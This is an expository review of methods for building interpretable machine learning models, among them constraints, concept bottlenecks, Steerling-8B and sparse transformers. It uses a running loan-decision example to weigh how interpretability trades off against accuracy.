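A constraint can guarantee that a feature's curve never falls. A penalty cannot, because training would still produce a falling curve if that improved the predictions enough. One way to impose this constraint is to define the curve by values at fixed points, joined by straight lines, and require each value to be at least as high as the one before. After every training step, the algorithm moves the values to the nearest ones that meet this requirement. For instance, it would change 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.45 and 0.45.

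A penalty makes more sense for smoothness than a constraint, since nobody can say exactly how much a curve may bend. The algorithm compares each point on the curve with its two neighbors. The penalty is zero if the three lie on a straight line and grows as the middle point moves away from the line.

To select features, Laub and colleagues trained ten small models and kept the features whose curves varied most. They then tried each pair of these features and kept the pairs that most improved predictions on held-out data. They used their judgment to decide how many to keep. In a test on synthetic data, the procedure found all eight of the ten features that affected the outcome and all three pairs that interacted. But the smoothness penalty flattened some real bends in one of the curves.

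They then predicted how many claims drivers would make, using data on 163,212 Belgian policies. The final model had seven features and five pairs. These are the results on policies that the models had not seen, where lower is better in every column:

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laub and colleagues' model | 0.3788 | 0.3679 | 0.2157 |
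| Ordinary neural network | 0.3795 | 0.3681 | 0.2172 |
| Boosted trees | 0.3798 | 0.3706 | 0.2244 |
| Generalized linear model | 0.3803 | 0.3686 | 0.2177 |
| Additive model with ordinary curves | 0.3840 | 0.3729 | 0.2388 |

Their model came first on all three measures, but the margins are so small that another random split of the data might well change the order. More usefully, the constraints did not visibly worsen its predictions. The model also kept the required direction for the bonus-malus score, which records a driver's past claims, so a worse score never lowered the expected number of claims.

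It is less clear whether people can easily understand the model. Laub and colleagues consider a model interpretable if it meets all the requirements on the list, and they did not test whether actuaries or drivers understand theirs. The whole model takes 12 charts to show. The car's age appears in four of them, a curve for its own effect and three heat maps that combine it with the driver's age, the fuel type and the longitude of the driver's home. A driver who asks how much her old car added to her premium would need all four charts, which would give her an exact answer but probably not one she could explain to a friend.

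### Asking people during the search

All these methods rely on somebody's guess about which properties help people. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, tried to replace the guess with measurements. They look for the model M that maximizes

p(X | M) × p(M)

The first factor is high if the model fits the data X. The second, the prior, is high if people find the model easy to use. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into the sum of a loss and a penalty, as in the earlier objective, except that here people's behavior determines the penalty.

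The researchers showed people a model and the facts of a case, and timed how long they took to work out the model's answer. A model scored higher if people were faster on average.

Testing every possible model on people would take too long, so the researchers first trained 500 decision trees for each of several datasets and considered only those above a set accuracy. They tested one tree on people and used the result to estimate response times for similar trees. They then chose another tree that they either expected people to use quickly or knew little about. After ten rounds they had a good candidate, although people had tried only a handful of the trees.

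Before involving people, Lage and colleagues used simulations to check how much the choice of penalty matters. They compared four common proxies for interpretability: the number of nodes in a tree, the number of features used, the average path length, and the average number of different features on a path. The best tree by one proxy could rank far down by another. Measuring the right property on a few cases could also be better than measuring the wrong one on many, which is encouraging because people can judge only a few cases.

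In the real experiments, seven machine learning researchers used trees to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and nine used them to predict whether mushrooms were poisonous. Response times fell over the ten rounds. The search never used the four proxies, but the mushroom tree it ended with had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and the income tree used the fewest features.

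If this holds up, no single penalty would be right for every task, which would support Rudin's view that each field needs its own criteria. But the samples were tiny, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Practice may also explain a little of the improvement, since one person who repeated the same quiz ten times got about two seconds faster. A pilot study with online workers was even less conclusive. The workers averaged 31.6 and 30.9 seconds on two trees with different path lengths, and their answers varied so much that the researchers abandoned this approach as too expensive.

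Response time is also a proxy, because it measures how quickly people can simulate a model, not whether they know which facts caused the decision. The participants were also experts, and a lender that timed its own data scientists could end up with a tree that its applicants find baffling. The lender could use a better task, such as asking applicants what would have changed a refusal, and the search would work the same way.

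### When the penalty misses the point

An algorithm minimizes the penalty its designers specified, which may not measure what they intended. Suppose a data broker sells the lender a secret score that predicts repayment as well as the three questions in the lender's tree combined. A tree that asks only whether this score is below 600 has two leaves instead of four and makes no more mistakes. Any penalty on the number of leaves favors this smaller tree, but a rejected applicant would learn only that her score was too low, and would understand less about the decision than she would from the larger tree.

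Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that solutions to their objective "would not necessarily be sufficiently interpretable to use in practice", though they expect well-designed constraints to help. They also warn against equating sparsity with interpretability. People can distrust a model that seems too simple for the subject, and Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. For loans, Rudin and colleagues suggest feeding the results of several small models, such as one for credit history and another for past defaults, into a larger model. This design would have more parts than a single short table, but each part would match a question that loan officers already ask.

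They recommend training many models that meet the known requirements, letting experts choose between them, and turning the experts' reasons into new requirements. A loan officer would probably reject the tree with the broker's score, and the designers could then ban features that nobody at the lender can explain. However, the new requirements depend on which experts make the choice. Loan officers already know what a debt ratio is, so they may never object to a question about it, even though most applicants would not understand the question.

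## Constraints in neural networks and language models

Banning features that nobody can explain works for a loan application, where every input is a named fact, but not for a photograph, where the same pixel may show fur in one picture and snow in the next. "Pixel 4,017 was bright" isn't a reason anyone could understand or dispute. Even a very sparse classifier, restricted to ten pixels, would explain nothing. Words have meanings, but their effect depends on the words around them. "Missed" counts against an applicant in "she missed a payment" and in her favor in "she has never missed a payment".

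*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear models and decision trees are readable only if their inputs are already concepts. Images and text don't meet that condition, so neural network researchers have constrained other things, such as how simple the network's behavior is, which inputs it responds to, which concepts it must use, or how many connections it has.

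### Networks that a small tree can imitate

An early attempt kept the network but penalized it if a small decision tree couldn't imitate its decisions. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, minimized

Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Ω(W)

where W stands for all the network's weights, yₙ is the right answer for example n, ŷₙ is the network's prediction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty Ω. To calculate Ω, they ran the network on training examples, trained a decision tree to reproduce its yes-or-no answers, and counted how many questions the tree asked per example on average. The lender's small tree asks one question about applicants who have missed a payment, two about those with a clean record and low debts, and three about the rest. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average is 1.75.

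Like the number of non-zero weights, the length of a tree's paths changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Wu and colleagues therefore used a second, much smaller network to estimate the average path length from the main network's weights. They trained it alongside the main network, on sets of weights for which they had built the tree and measured the true length. The estimate changes smoothly, so it provides a gradient for training the main network.

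They tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive care patients with sepsis. At average path lengths of 2 to 10, the tree penalty gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than penalties on weight size. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The networks also usually beat decision trees of similar length trained directly on the data. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data, much as the asthma effect did.

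However, the hospital would be using the network, and the tree agreed with it on only 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. When they disagree, a doctor who reads the tree is wrong about the network's decision, so she can't be right about its cause. Even when they agree about a patient, the tree correctly identifies a but-for cause only if they also agree about a hypothetical patient who differs in that one fact. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) extended the method to situations that a single tree fits badly, by using a separate tree for each of several predefined regions. A lender could have one tree for first-time borrowers and another for returning customers. But all these trees split on the network's inputs, so the method still needs inputs that people can name.

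### Penalties on input gradients

An annotator who can't name a single pixel can still draw a line around the snow in a picture of a wolf. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made use of such knowledge. As Wu and colleagues describe it, they penalized a network's sensitivity to features that somebody had marked as less relevant. A simple penalty of this kind is

λ Σₙ Σⱼ Aₙⱼ (∂ŷₙ/∂xₙⱼ)²

where Aₙⱼ is 1 if the annotator marked input j of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as that input changes. Relying on snow may lower the ordinary loss, but it now raises the penalty, so training favors a network that uses the animal instead.

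Discouraging particular causes constrains the cause of a decision more directly than limiting a model's size does, but it requires someone to know in advance which causes are wrong. Asthma, for example, is relevant to pneumonia, and nobody would have thought to mark it as irrelevant.

The gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a network is already almost certain that a picture shows a wolf, slightly darkening one patch of snow may barely alter its output, although removing all the snow would reverse the answer. The penalty would then be close to zero even though the snow was a but-for cause of the prediction. And as Wu and colleagues object, a list of the relevant features doesn't let anyone work out the prediction.

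### Prototypes

Another approach from the same period constrains what the network compares a picture with. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen and colleagues built a network around prototypes, which in this case are pieces of training images. The network measures how similar parts of a new picture are to each prototype, and its score for a class is a weighted sum of those similarities:

score for class k = Σⱼ wₖⱼ × similarity(x, pⱼ)

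where pⱼ is a prototype and wₖⱼ is how much it counts towards class k. A user can look at the prototypes that contributed most and see, for example, that the network matched this bird's head with the head of a bird it was trained on. The rival lender that compares each applicant with four old files works in a similar way.

The comparison shows users two pictures that the network matched, but not what makes them alike. The network might have matched the heads by their color, their shape or the sky behind them. Users naturally assume that the network relied on the same likeness they see, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

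Prototypes are more reliable when people arrange them to represent a known property. Barbiero and colleagues tested Moondream2, a model that handles both images and text, by showing it pairs of pictures of the same handwritten digit and asking which was redder. It made many mistakes, and some of its answers depended on which picture came first. They then arranged a series of reference pictures by redness, matched each test picture with the nearest reference in the model's internal representation, and ranked the test pictures by their matches. The ranking was perfect, without any further training. The model's image encoder evidently contained information about redness, and the errors probably arose when the model turned it into an answer.

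### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model uses named properties from the start. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarize it as two functions in a row:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

The first function, φ, turns the input into scores for a list of concepts, and ψ makes the decision from these scores alone. In the original version, ψ is a weighted sum. Training needs the right answer and the right concepts for every example, and the objective contains a loss for each:

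prediction loss + λ × concept loss

If the lender's applications were scanned forms, φ would be a neural network that reads the three boxes, and ψ would be the points table. An applicant can understand ψ as easily as before, even though φ may have millions of weights.

The bottleneck also lets people apply the but-for test to concepts, which they can't usefully do with pixels. If φ mistakes a coffee stain for a missed payment, a loan officer can set that concept to 0 and see whether the decision changes. If it does, she learns that the supposed missed payment caused the refusal, and the same change corrects the mistake. She wouldn't learn why φ misread the stain, because the network that reads the form is as opaque as any other.

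### Concepts that carry hidden information

A bottleneck guarantees that decisions depend only on the concept scores, but a score can encode information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender.

The loan rule shows how it can happen. Suppose the lender labels only two concepts, missed payments and heavy debts, but the form still has the box for a new job. Training could then produce these scores:

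| Applicant with no missed payment | Score for "heavy debts" | Decision if the cutoff is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts, new or older job | 0 | Lend |
| Heavy debts, older job | 0.8 | Lend |
| Heavy debts, new job | 1 | Refuse |

A missed payment adds 2, so applicants with one are always over the cutoff. The model makes the same decision as the original points table for all eight kinds of applicant, although job tenure isn't one of its concepts, because the difference between 0.8 and 1 contains that information. If an auditor rounds the scores to check them against the labels, every one is correct. Using 0.8 instead of 1 slightly raises the concept loss, but the improvement in the decisions can easily outweigh this.

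The applicant with heavy debts and a new job would hear that the lender refused her because of her debts. That's true, and she would get the loan if she paid them off. But her new job is also a but-for cause, and it has no label in the model. She might be puzzled to learn that a colleague with equally heavy debts got a loan.

Madsen and colleagues describe leakage as a failure of meaning rather than causation, because an explanation can correctly predict the effect of changing a variable even when the variable's label is incomplete. A test of leakage therefore has to compare cases that have the same concept labels but different inputs. If the lender's decisions differ between applicants with matching labels, information not captured by the labels must be affecting those decisions.

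One remedy is to train ψ on the true labels instead of φ's scores. Barbiero and colleagues did this in their experiments to keep information about the task out of the concepts. Because the labels are only zeros and ones, ψ can't learn to treat 0.8 and 1 differently, and training doesn't push φ to encode the job in the decimals of its scores. The lender could also round every score before deciding.

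Both remedies would make the lender's model somewhat less accurate. With two concepts that encode only what they name, the model can't tell heavily indebted people with new jobs from those who have held their jobs longer, so it misclassifies at least one of the eight kinds of applicant. The lender can fix this by adding the missing concept. Nobody can list every concept that matters in language, so concept-based language models usually have an extra channel for everything the named concepts leave out.

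### A language model with named concepts

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest public language model built in this way. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents the model as the first interpretable one that can trace any token (a word or piece of a word) to the input, concepts and training data.

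To build it, Madsen and colleagues first compiled a list of concepts. They had a language model tag 44 million passages from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, grouped the roughly 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and had the model name each group. After merging duplicates and adding some labels for qualities such as tone, they had 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then assigned these to passages throughout a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

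Steerling-8B has an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, followed by a concept module. The transformer produces a list of numbers, h, for each token. The module splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. The last step of the model is linear, so the score for any output token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. If the score for "refuse" were 2.9, the concept of late payment might account for 1.4, personal debt for 0.9, unnamed concepts for 0.5 and the remainder for 0.1.

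The labels apply to whole passages, but the model scores concepts token by token. The concept loss therefore combines the scores into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for three tokens combine to give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Madsen and colleagues use additional losses to make the unnamed concepts cover what the named ones miss, and they randomly switch off parts of ε during training so that the model doesn't rely on it. Without such measures, ε could make up most of the sum, which would still be exact but useless as an explanation.

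Steerling-8B's training also makes the but-for test more meaningful for text. To find out how much a word mattered, a researcher can replace it with a blank and see how the output changes. Most language models were not trained on blanks, so the change may have little to do with the word's importance. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in randomly masked tokens, so a blank is a familiar input that represents missing information.

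The model is still useful under the constraint. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark results are within roughly 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

People might still not understand Steerling-8B's reasons. The researchers showed nine people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts on a five-point scale, without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The machine-written names evidently fit these word lists, but the lists came from the labeled passages, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show that a variable inside the model represents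 the concept it is named after.

Users can strengthen or suppress Steerling-8B's concepts without retraining the model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) replaced the model's concept scores with chosen values and concluded that methods based on models' internal workings can't correct the models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. It describes Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, but only 8% of them are by Madsen and colleagues' count, so its result may not carry over to other subjects.

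### The Standard Interpretable Model

Designers of these models chose their constraints mostly by judgment. The Standard Interpretable Model, which Barbiero and colleagues first published in June 2026 and have since revised, is an attempt to derive the constraints from assumptions about the user. The 2025 definition by Barbiero and colleagues asked whether a model and a user would reach the same result. The new framework specifies how to train a model for a user who has a fixed vocabulary, attaches a meaning to each word, and has limited time to reason. It has three premises:

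- The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept.
- The model's predictions depend only on these shared concepts.
- The model combines the concepts in a way that the user can follow.

Barbiero and colleagues express each premise as a symmetry, a statement about what must stay the same when something else changes. They then turn each symmetry into a quantity that is zero when the premise holds.

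For shared meaning, they require the model's concept score to rise whenever the user would say that the concept has increased. If a loan officer considers debts of 60% of income heavier than debts of 45%, the model must give the first applicant the higher score for "heavy debts". The scores needn't match any particular numbers. The penalty is

𝟙[Δcʰ > 0] × γ(Δc)

where Δcʰ is the change according to the user and Δc the change according to the model. The first factor is 1 when the user sees an increase and 0 otherwise. The second is zero if the model's score also rises.

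For the second premise, they compare the directions in which a small change to the input affects the output with those in which it affects the concepts:

1 − ‖Q_cᵀ Q_f‖² / rank(∇f)

Q_f and Q_c describe the two sets of directions, and the rank counts the independent directions that affect the output. The result is 0 if the concepts account for all of these directions and 1 if they account for none. If two independent directions affect the output and the concepts account for only one, the result is 0.5.

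The third constraint depends on what the user can follow. For someone who understands only weighted sums, the function f must equal the average of its values on either side of any point:

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

A straight line passes this test. The function c² fails it because, at c = 3 and δ = 1, the average of its values at c + δ and c − δ is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, while its value at c is 9. Another user could have a test that allows functions made of flat steps, such as decision trees.

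The lender's leaking model would satisfy all three constraints. It gives everyone with heavy debts a higher "heavy debts" score than anyone without them, and its decision is a weighted sum of only the two concept scores. The first constraint checks pairs in which the user sees an increase, so it ignores the difference between scores of 0.8 and 1 for two applicants with the same debts. Training ψ on true labels, as Barbiero and colleagues did, would deal with this, but the constraints don't require it.

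### In the loss or in the architecture

Designers can add the three quantities to the training loss of any network, each with its own weight, or build a network that can't violate them. A concept bottleneck, for example, meets the second constraint by construction, because ψ receives nothing except the concepts. (Barbiero and colleagues also describe training in the language of physics, with the loss as a landscape and the parameters as a moving particle. The resulting algorithm is gradient descent with momentum, which engineers already use.)

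Barbiero and colleagues tested the two ways on small synthetic problems. When they penalized violations of the second constraint at a single point, the network nearly satisfied it there after about 1,000 rounds of training, but its predictions elsewhere still used information outside the concept. The network with the constraint in its architecture satisfied it everywhere. In another test, an ordinary network matched the human concept scores most closely but also put the most pairs in the wrong order. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model's concept matches a person's.

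They also applied the second measure to existing language models. For Qwen2.5, they tested whether the prediction depended on the model's written chain of thought, and the violation was above 0.8, close to the maximum. For Steerling-8B, it fell below 0.1 once they included the 500 or so most active named concepts, about 1.5% of the total.

This makes Steerling-8B look far more interpretable than a chain of thought, but the calculation left out the model's roughly 101,000 unnamed concepts. It therefore shows that few of the named concepts matter, but not that the named concepts determine the output. Even 500 concepts per prediction is far more than the one or two causes people want in an explanation. Keeping only the top 16 made the output depend on exactly those concepts, but the predictions got worse.

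### Whether a residual removes the trade-off

Barbiero and colleagues argue that a model can be both interpretable and accurate, though people often assume that interpretable models must be less accurate. Designers can achieve both by adding a residual, a second component that supplies what the interpretable part's concepts miss, provided it meets two conditions. Isolation means that the residual does not influence how the interpretable part learns. Consistency means that changing a concept has the same effect on the full model's output as on the interpretable part's output.

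To achieve isolation, they train the interpretable part F on its own loss. The residual r then learns to correct F's output, while a "stop-gradient" prevents that training from altering F:

loss(F(c), y) for the interpretable part

loss(stop[F(c)] + r(x), y) for the residual

If both parts learned together, the residual might quickly fit the data by itself and leave F with little to learn.

They compared four interpretable designs with an ordinary language model. All five had a small transformer with four layers and learned from simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The interpretable ones used 623 concepts. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also measured how much the predictions changed when someone changed a concept:

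| Design | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4.21 million | Lowest | No concepts |
| Bottleneck without a residual | 4.92 million | More than 10 times the ordinary model's | Largest |
| Bottleneck with an unrestricted residual | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of the plain bottleneck's |
| Small version of Steerling | 6.07 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Smallest |
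| Bottleneck with an isolated residual | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four interpretable designs | About two-thirds of the plain bottleneck's |

In a test of whether researchers could make the model use words related to a concept, the small Steerling responded as strongly as the plain bottleneck. Its result isn't quite comparable, because the researchers had to insert the concept in an early layer instead of changing the concept's score.

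The isolated residual is clearly better than the unrestricted one, since it gives better predictions and leaves the concepts more influence. But the experiment doesn't show that bad design caused the trade-off. When the researchers switched the residual off, the best model's perplexity rose to about the level of the plain bottleneck, so the extra accuracy came from the residual, which people can't read. Barbiero and colleagues list this design as satisfying the second premise, which requires predictions to depend only on shared concepts, but with the residual on, predictions also depend on the residual.

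Their own theory explains why a residual can't avoid this. If Z is the input, C the concepts, Y the right answer and Ŷ the interpretable part's prediction, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I measures shared information. Concepts come from the input, so they can't contain more information about the answer than it does, and they usually contain less. There is no trade-off when the concepts include everything relevant, as the lender's three facts do. Simple stories evidently require more than 623 concepts, or a less restrictive way of combining them.

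A well-behaved residual is still useful to someone who wants to know the cause of a decision. Suppose the lender's interpretable part uses only missed payments and debts, and a residual adds 1 point for a new job. An applicant with heavy debts and a new job gets 1 point from each, so the lender refuses her. Because the residual is consistent, the lender can truthfully tell her that paying off her debts would reduce her score to 1 and get her the loan. It can also tell her that the other point came from something it can't name. This explanation is incomplete, but unlike one from the leaking model, it shows her that part of the cause is missing.

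### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a constraint that involves no named concepts. They trained small language models on Python code with a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights rather than a penalty on them. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They allowed all the weights at first and gradually lowered the limit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

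A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network. The researchers expected each behavior to use a small, separate circuit, and measured this on 20 simple tasks. In one, the model has to close a piece of text in the code with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other part frozen at its average value. They then counted the connections in each set and averaged the counts over the tasks.

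The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The models could still do the task with the parts outside a circuit frozen, but freezing the parts inside it severely damaged their performance, so the circuits cause the behavior.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.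 Using a mechanism to predict mistakes before seeing them is better evidence of understanding than giving a plausible description.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. In early tests, researchers changed the sparse model's record of which type of quotation mark was used and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other type.

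Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. Still, as Barbiero and colleagues note, sparsity limits how a model computes, but not what its parts mean. Nothing in the training ensures that a neuron will correspond to a concept people already have.

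### Training freely and analyzing afterwards

Most research on the inner workings of language models involves no such constraints. Developers train the most capable model they can, and researchers then try to work out what it learned. Madsen and colleagues, who propose a rival approach, argue that this is unreliable because nobody trained the model to make the explanations valid. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier that looks for a concept in a model's internal values, can find the concept even if the model never uses it. Sparse autoencoders, which break the internal values down into simpler features, can find different features in the same model when researchers train them from different random starting values. These problems are real, but researchers can often test a suspected cause by changing it and watching the output. They can also study the models that people actually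 use, whereas Gao and colleagues' method requires far too much computation for those. The explanations are mostly useful to specialists. An engineer could use a diagram of neurons and attention heads to find a fault in the lender's model, and an examiner might do so with expert help, but a rejected applicant would still need someone to tell her that her debts were the reason.

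## What constraints cost in accuracy and computation

Many researchers assume that making a model easier to understand means making it less accurate. A chart that the US defense research agency DARPA used to present its explainable AI program shows performance falling as explainability rises. The statistician Leo Breiman argued much the same in 2001 and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

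Rudin and colleagues reject this view. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they write that "no scientific evidence" supports a general trade-off once one takes into account the whole process of turning data into knowledge. They concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in extremely small models. The dispute is about whether the best model that people can follow, whatever its form, has to be noticeably worse than the best black box, not about whether a tree with one question will predict as well as a good tree with ten.

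People who can read a model can use it to find mistakes in the data, a benefit that comparisons of algorithms on a fixed dataset don't measure. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes her work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The power company's engineers could comment on the linear model, and their comments helped her team correct the data and redefine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

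### Interpretability as a smaller set of models

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyze the trade-off without defining interpretability. They assume that someone has already judged whether each model in a hypothesis class H is interpretable. The interpretable models form a subset, H_I. Training picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the training examples, either from all of H or only from H_I. The effect of requiring interpretability on accuracy is the difference between the two models' error on new cases.

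That error has two parts:

R(ĥ) = R\*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R\*(H)]

Here ĥ is the model that training picks, and R(ĥ) is the share of new cases it gets wrong. R\*(H), the approximation error, is the lowest share that any model in H could achieve, so it remains even if training finds the best model. The term in brackets is the estimation error, which arises because training uses only a sample and may not pick the best model in H.

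A constraint can't reduce the approximation error. Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best model in H is at least as good as the best in H_I. If the best tree of any size misclassifies 5% of new applicants, the best tree with four leaves misclassifies at least 5%.

The estimation error can fall. Let h\* be the best model in the class, and let a model's gap be the difference between its error on the training examples and its error on new cases. Training picked ĥ, so ĥ makes no more mistakes than h\* on the training examples. It can do worse on new cases only if the sample flattered ĥ, was unkind to h\*, or both. Therefore

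R(ĥ) − R(h\*) ≤ gap(ĥ) + gap(h\*) ≤ 2 × the largest gap in the class

The largest gap in a subset can't exceed the largest gap in the full set, so a constraint either lowers the upper bound on the estimation error or leaves it unchanged. In practice, the error itself often falls too.

A formula that Rudin and Carlson give shows how large this effect can be. If a class contains |F| models and there are n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ no model's error on new cases exceeds its training error by more than

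√[(log |F| + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose the lender records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant. They make 1,024 kinds of applicant, so there are 2^1024 possible rules for whom to refuse. If the lender considers only tables with whole-number points from −5 to 5 and a whole-number cutoff from −50 to 50, there are about 2.6 trillion. With δ at 5%, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Rules allowed | With 1,000 past loans | With 100,000 past loans |
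|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 60 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Points tables only | 13 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |

Actual gaps are usually much smaller than these ceilings. But the constraint clearly offers more protection when there are few past loans.

### When a constraint helps and when it hurts

Whether the lender gains or loses depends on which part of the error changes more. Suppose the two classes have these errors:

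| Past loans | Models allowed | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 1,000 | Interpretable only | 7% | 2% | **9%** |
| 100,000 | All | 5% | 0.5% | **5.5%** |
| 100,000 | Interpretable only | 7% | 0.1% | 7.1% |

The constraint adds 2 percentage points of approximation error however many loans there are. With 1,000 loans, it also removes 6 points of estimation error, so the lender makes 40 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. With 100,000 loans, it removes only 0.4 points, so the lender makes 16 more wrong decisions per 1,000.

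Researchers who report a trade-off and those who report none could therefore both be right about their own data. A hospital with a few hundred patients may get better predictions from a short points table than from a neural network, while a bank with millions of customers may not.

Small classes usually suit small samples, except when some model in the full class makes almost no mistakes. The full class's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to C/n instead of √(C/n), where C measures the capacity of the class and n is the number of examples. Suppose the full class has a capacity of 100, the interpretable class has a capacity of 10, and there are 10,000 examples. Ignoring constants, the full class has an estimation error of 100/10,000, or 1%, if it contains a nearly perfect model. If the interpretable class doesn't contain one, its estimation error is √(10/10,000), or about 3.2%.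 The constraint could then increase both the approximation error and the estimation error.

Dziugaite and colleagues describe their model as simplified, and some of what they leave out is central to Miller's definition. They replace his "degree" with a yes-or-no judgment, so a tree with four leaves and one with twelve might count as equally interpretable. The judgment can vary by audience, but it must be the same for everyone in a given audience. It also applies to whole models, so a huge tree would probably fall outside H_I even though each applicant could follow her own path through it.

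The judgment also can't depend on the training sample. Suppose a loan officer looks at 20 trees trained on the same 1,000 loans and keeps the ones that make sense to her. She may be choosing trees that make chance patterns in those loans look plausible, and the argument about gaps no longer applies. Rudin and colleagues' advice to let experts choose between trained models carries the same risk. The lender could keep the guarantee by having the loan officer base her judgments on a separate set of loans.

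### The price of a readable formula

The analysis so far assumes that the algorithm can find the best model in the class. This search may take far too long, and requiring the model to be readable can make it take even longer.

Suppose the lender wants a rule with at most three grounds for refusal, each of them a list of conditions. For example, it might refuse anyone who

- has missed a payment (M), or
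- has heavy debts (D) and a new job (J), or
- has no savings (S) and a recent refusal from another lender (R).

Computer scientists call this a three-term formula in disjunctive normal form. A rejected applicant can easily find the ground that applies to her. But learning such a formula from examples is hard, even when one fits every example. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists don't expect. That equality would mean that a large family of apparently intractable problems had fast randomized solutions.

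The lender can write the same rule in another form by taking one condition from each ground in every possible way:

(M or D or S) and (M or D or R) and (M or J or S) and (M or J or R)

An applicant is refused if she meets at least one condition in each of the four groups. This longer form is easy to learn. A computer lists every possible group of three conditions and crosses out a group if someone the lender should refuse meets none of its conditions. The groups in the true rule survive, because everyone who should be refused meets at least one condition in each, and they are enough to let everyone else through. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 40 possible conditions and 40³, or 64,000, groups, which a computer can check in moments.

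But thousands of groups might remain, and no applicant could read them all. The longer form may also need more data. By the bounds that Dziugaite and colleagues quote, the number of examples grows with the number of facts for the short form and with the cube of that number for the long one. For 20 facts, the cube is 8,000. So the lender can save computation by giving up readability, but it may have to collect more loan records. The shortcut also requires some three-term formula to fit the data perfectly, which would hardly ever happen with real loan records.

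Such proofs concern the worst case, and researchers disagree about how hard the problem is in practice. Rudin writes that computers can now find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that optimal trees are feasible only up to a depth of four questions and often overfit. But a tree of that depth can have 16 leaves, so the limit matters most for trees that many people would struggle to follow anyway.

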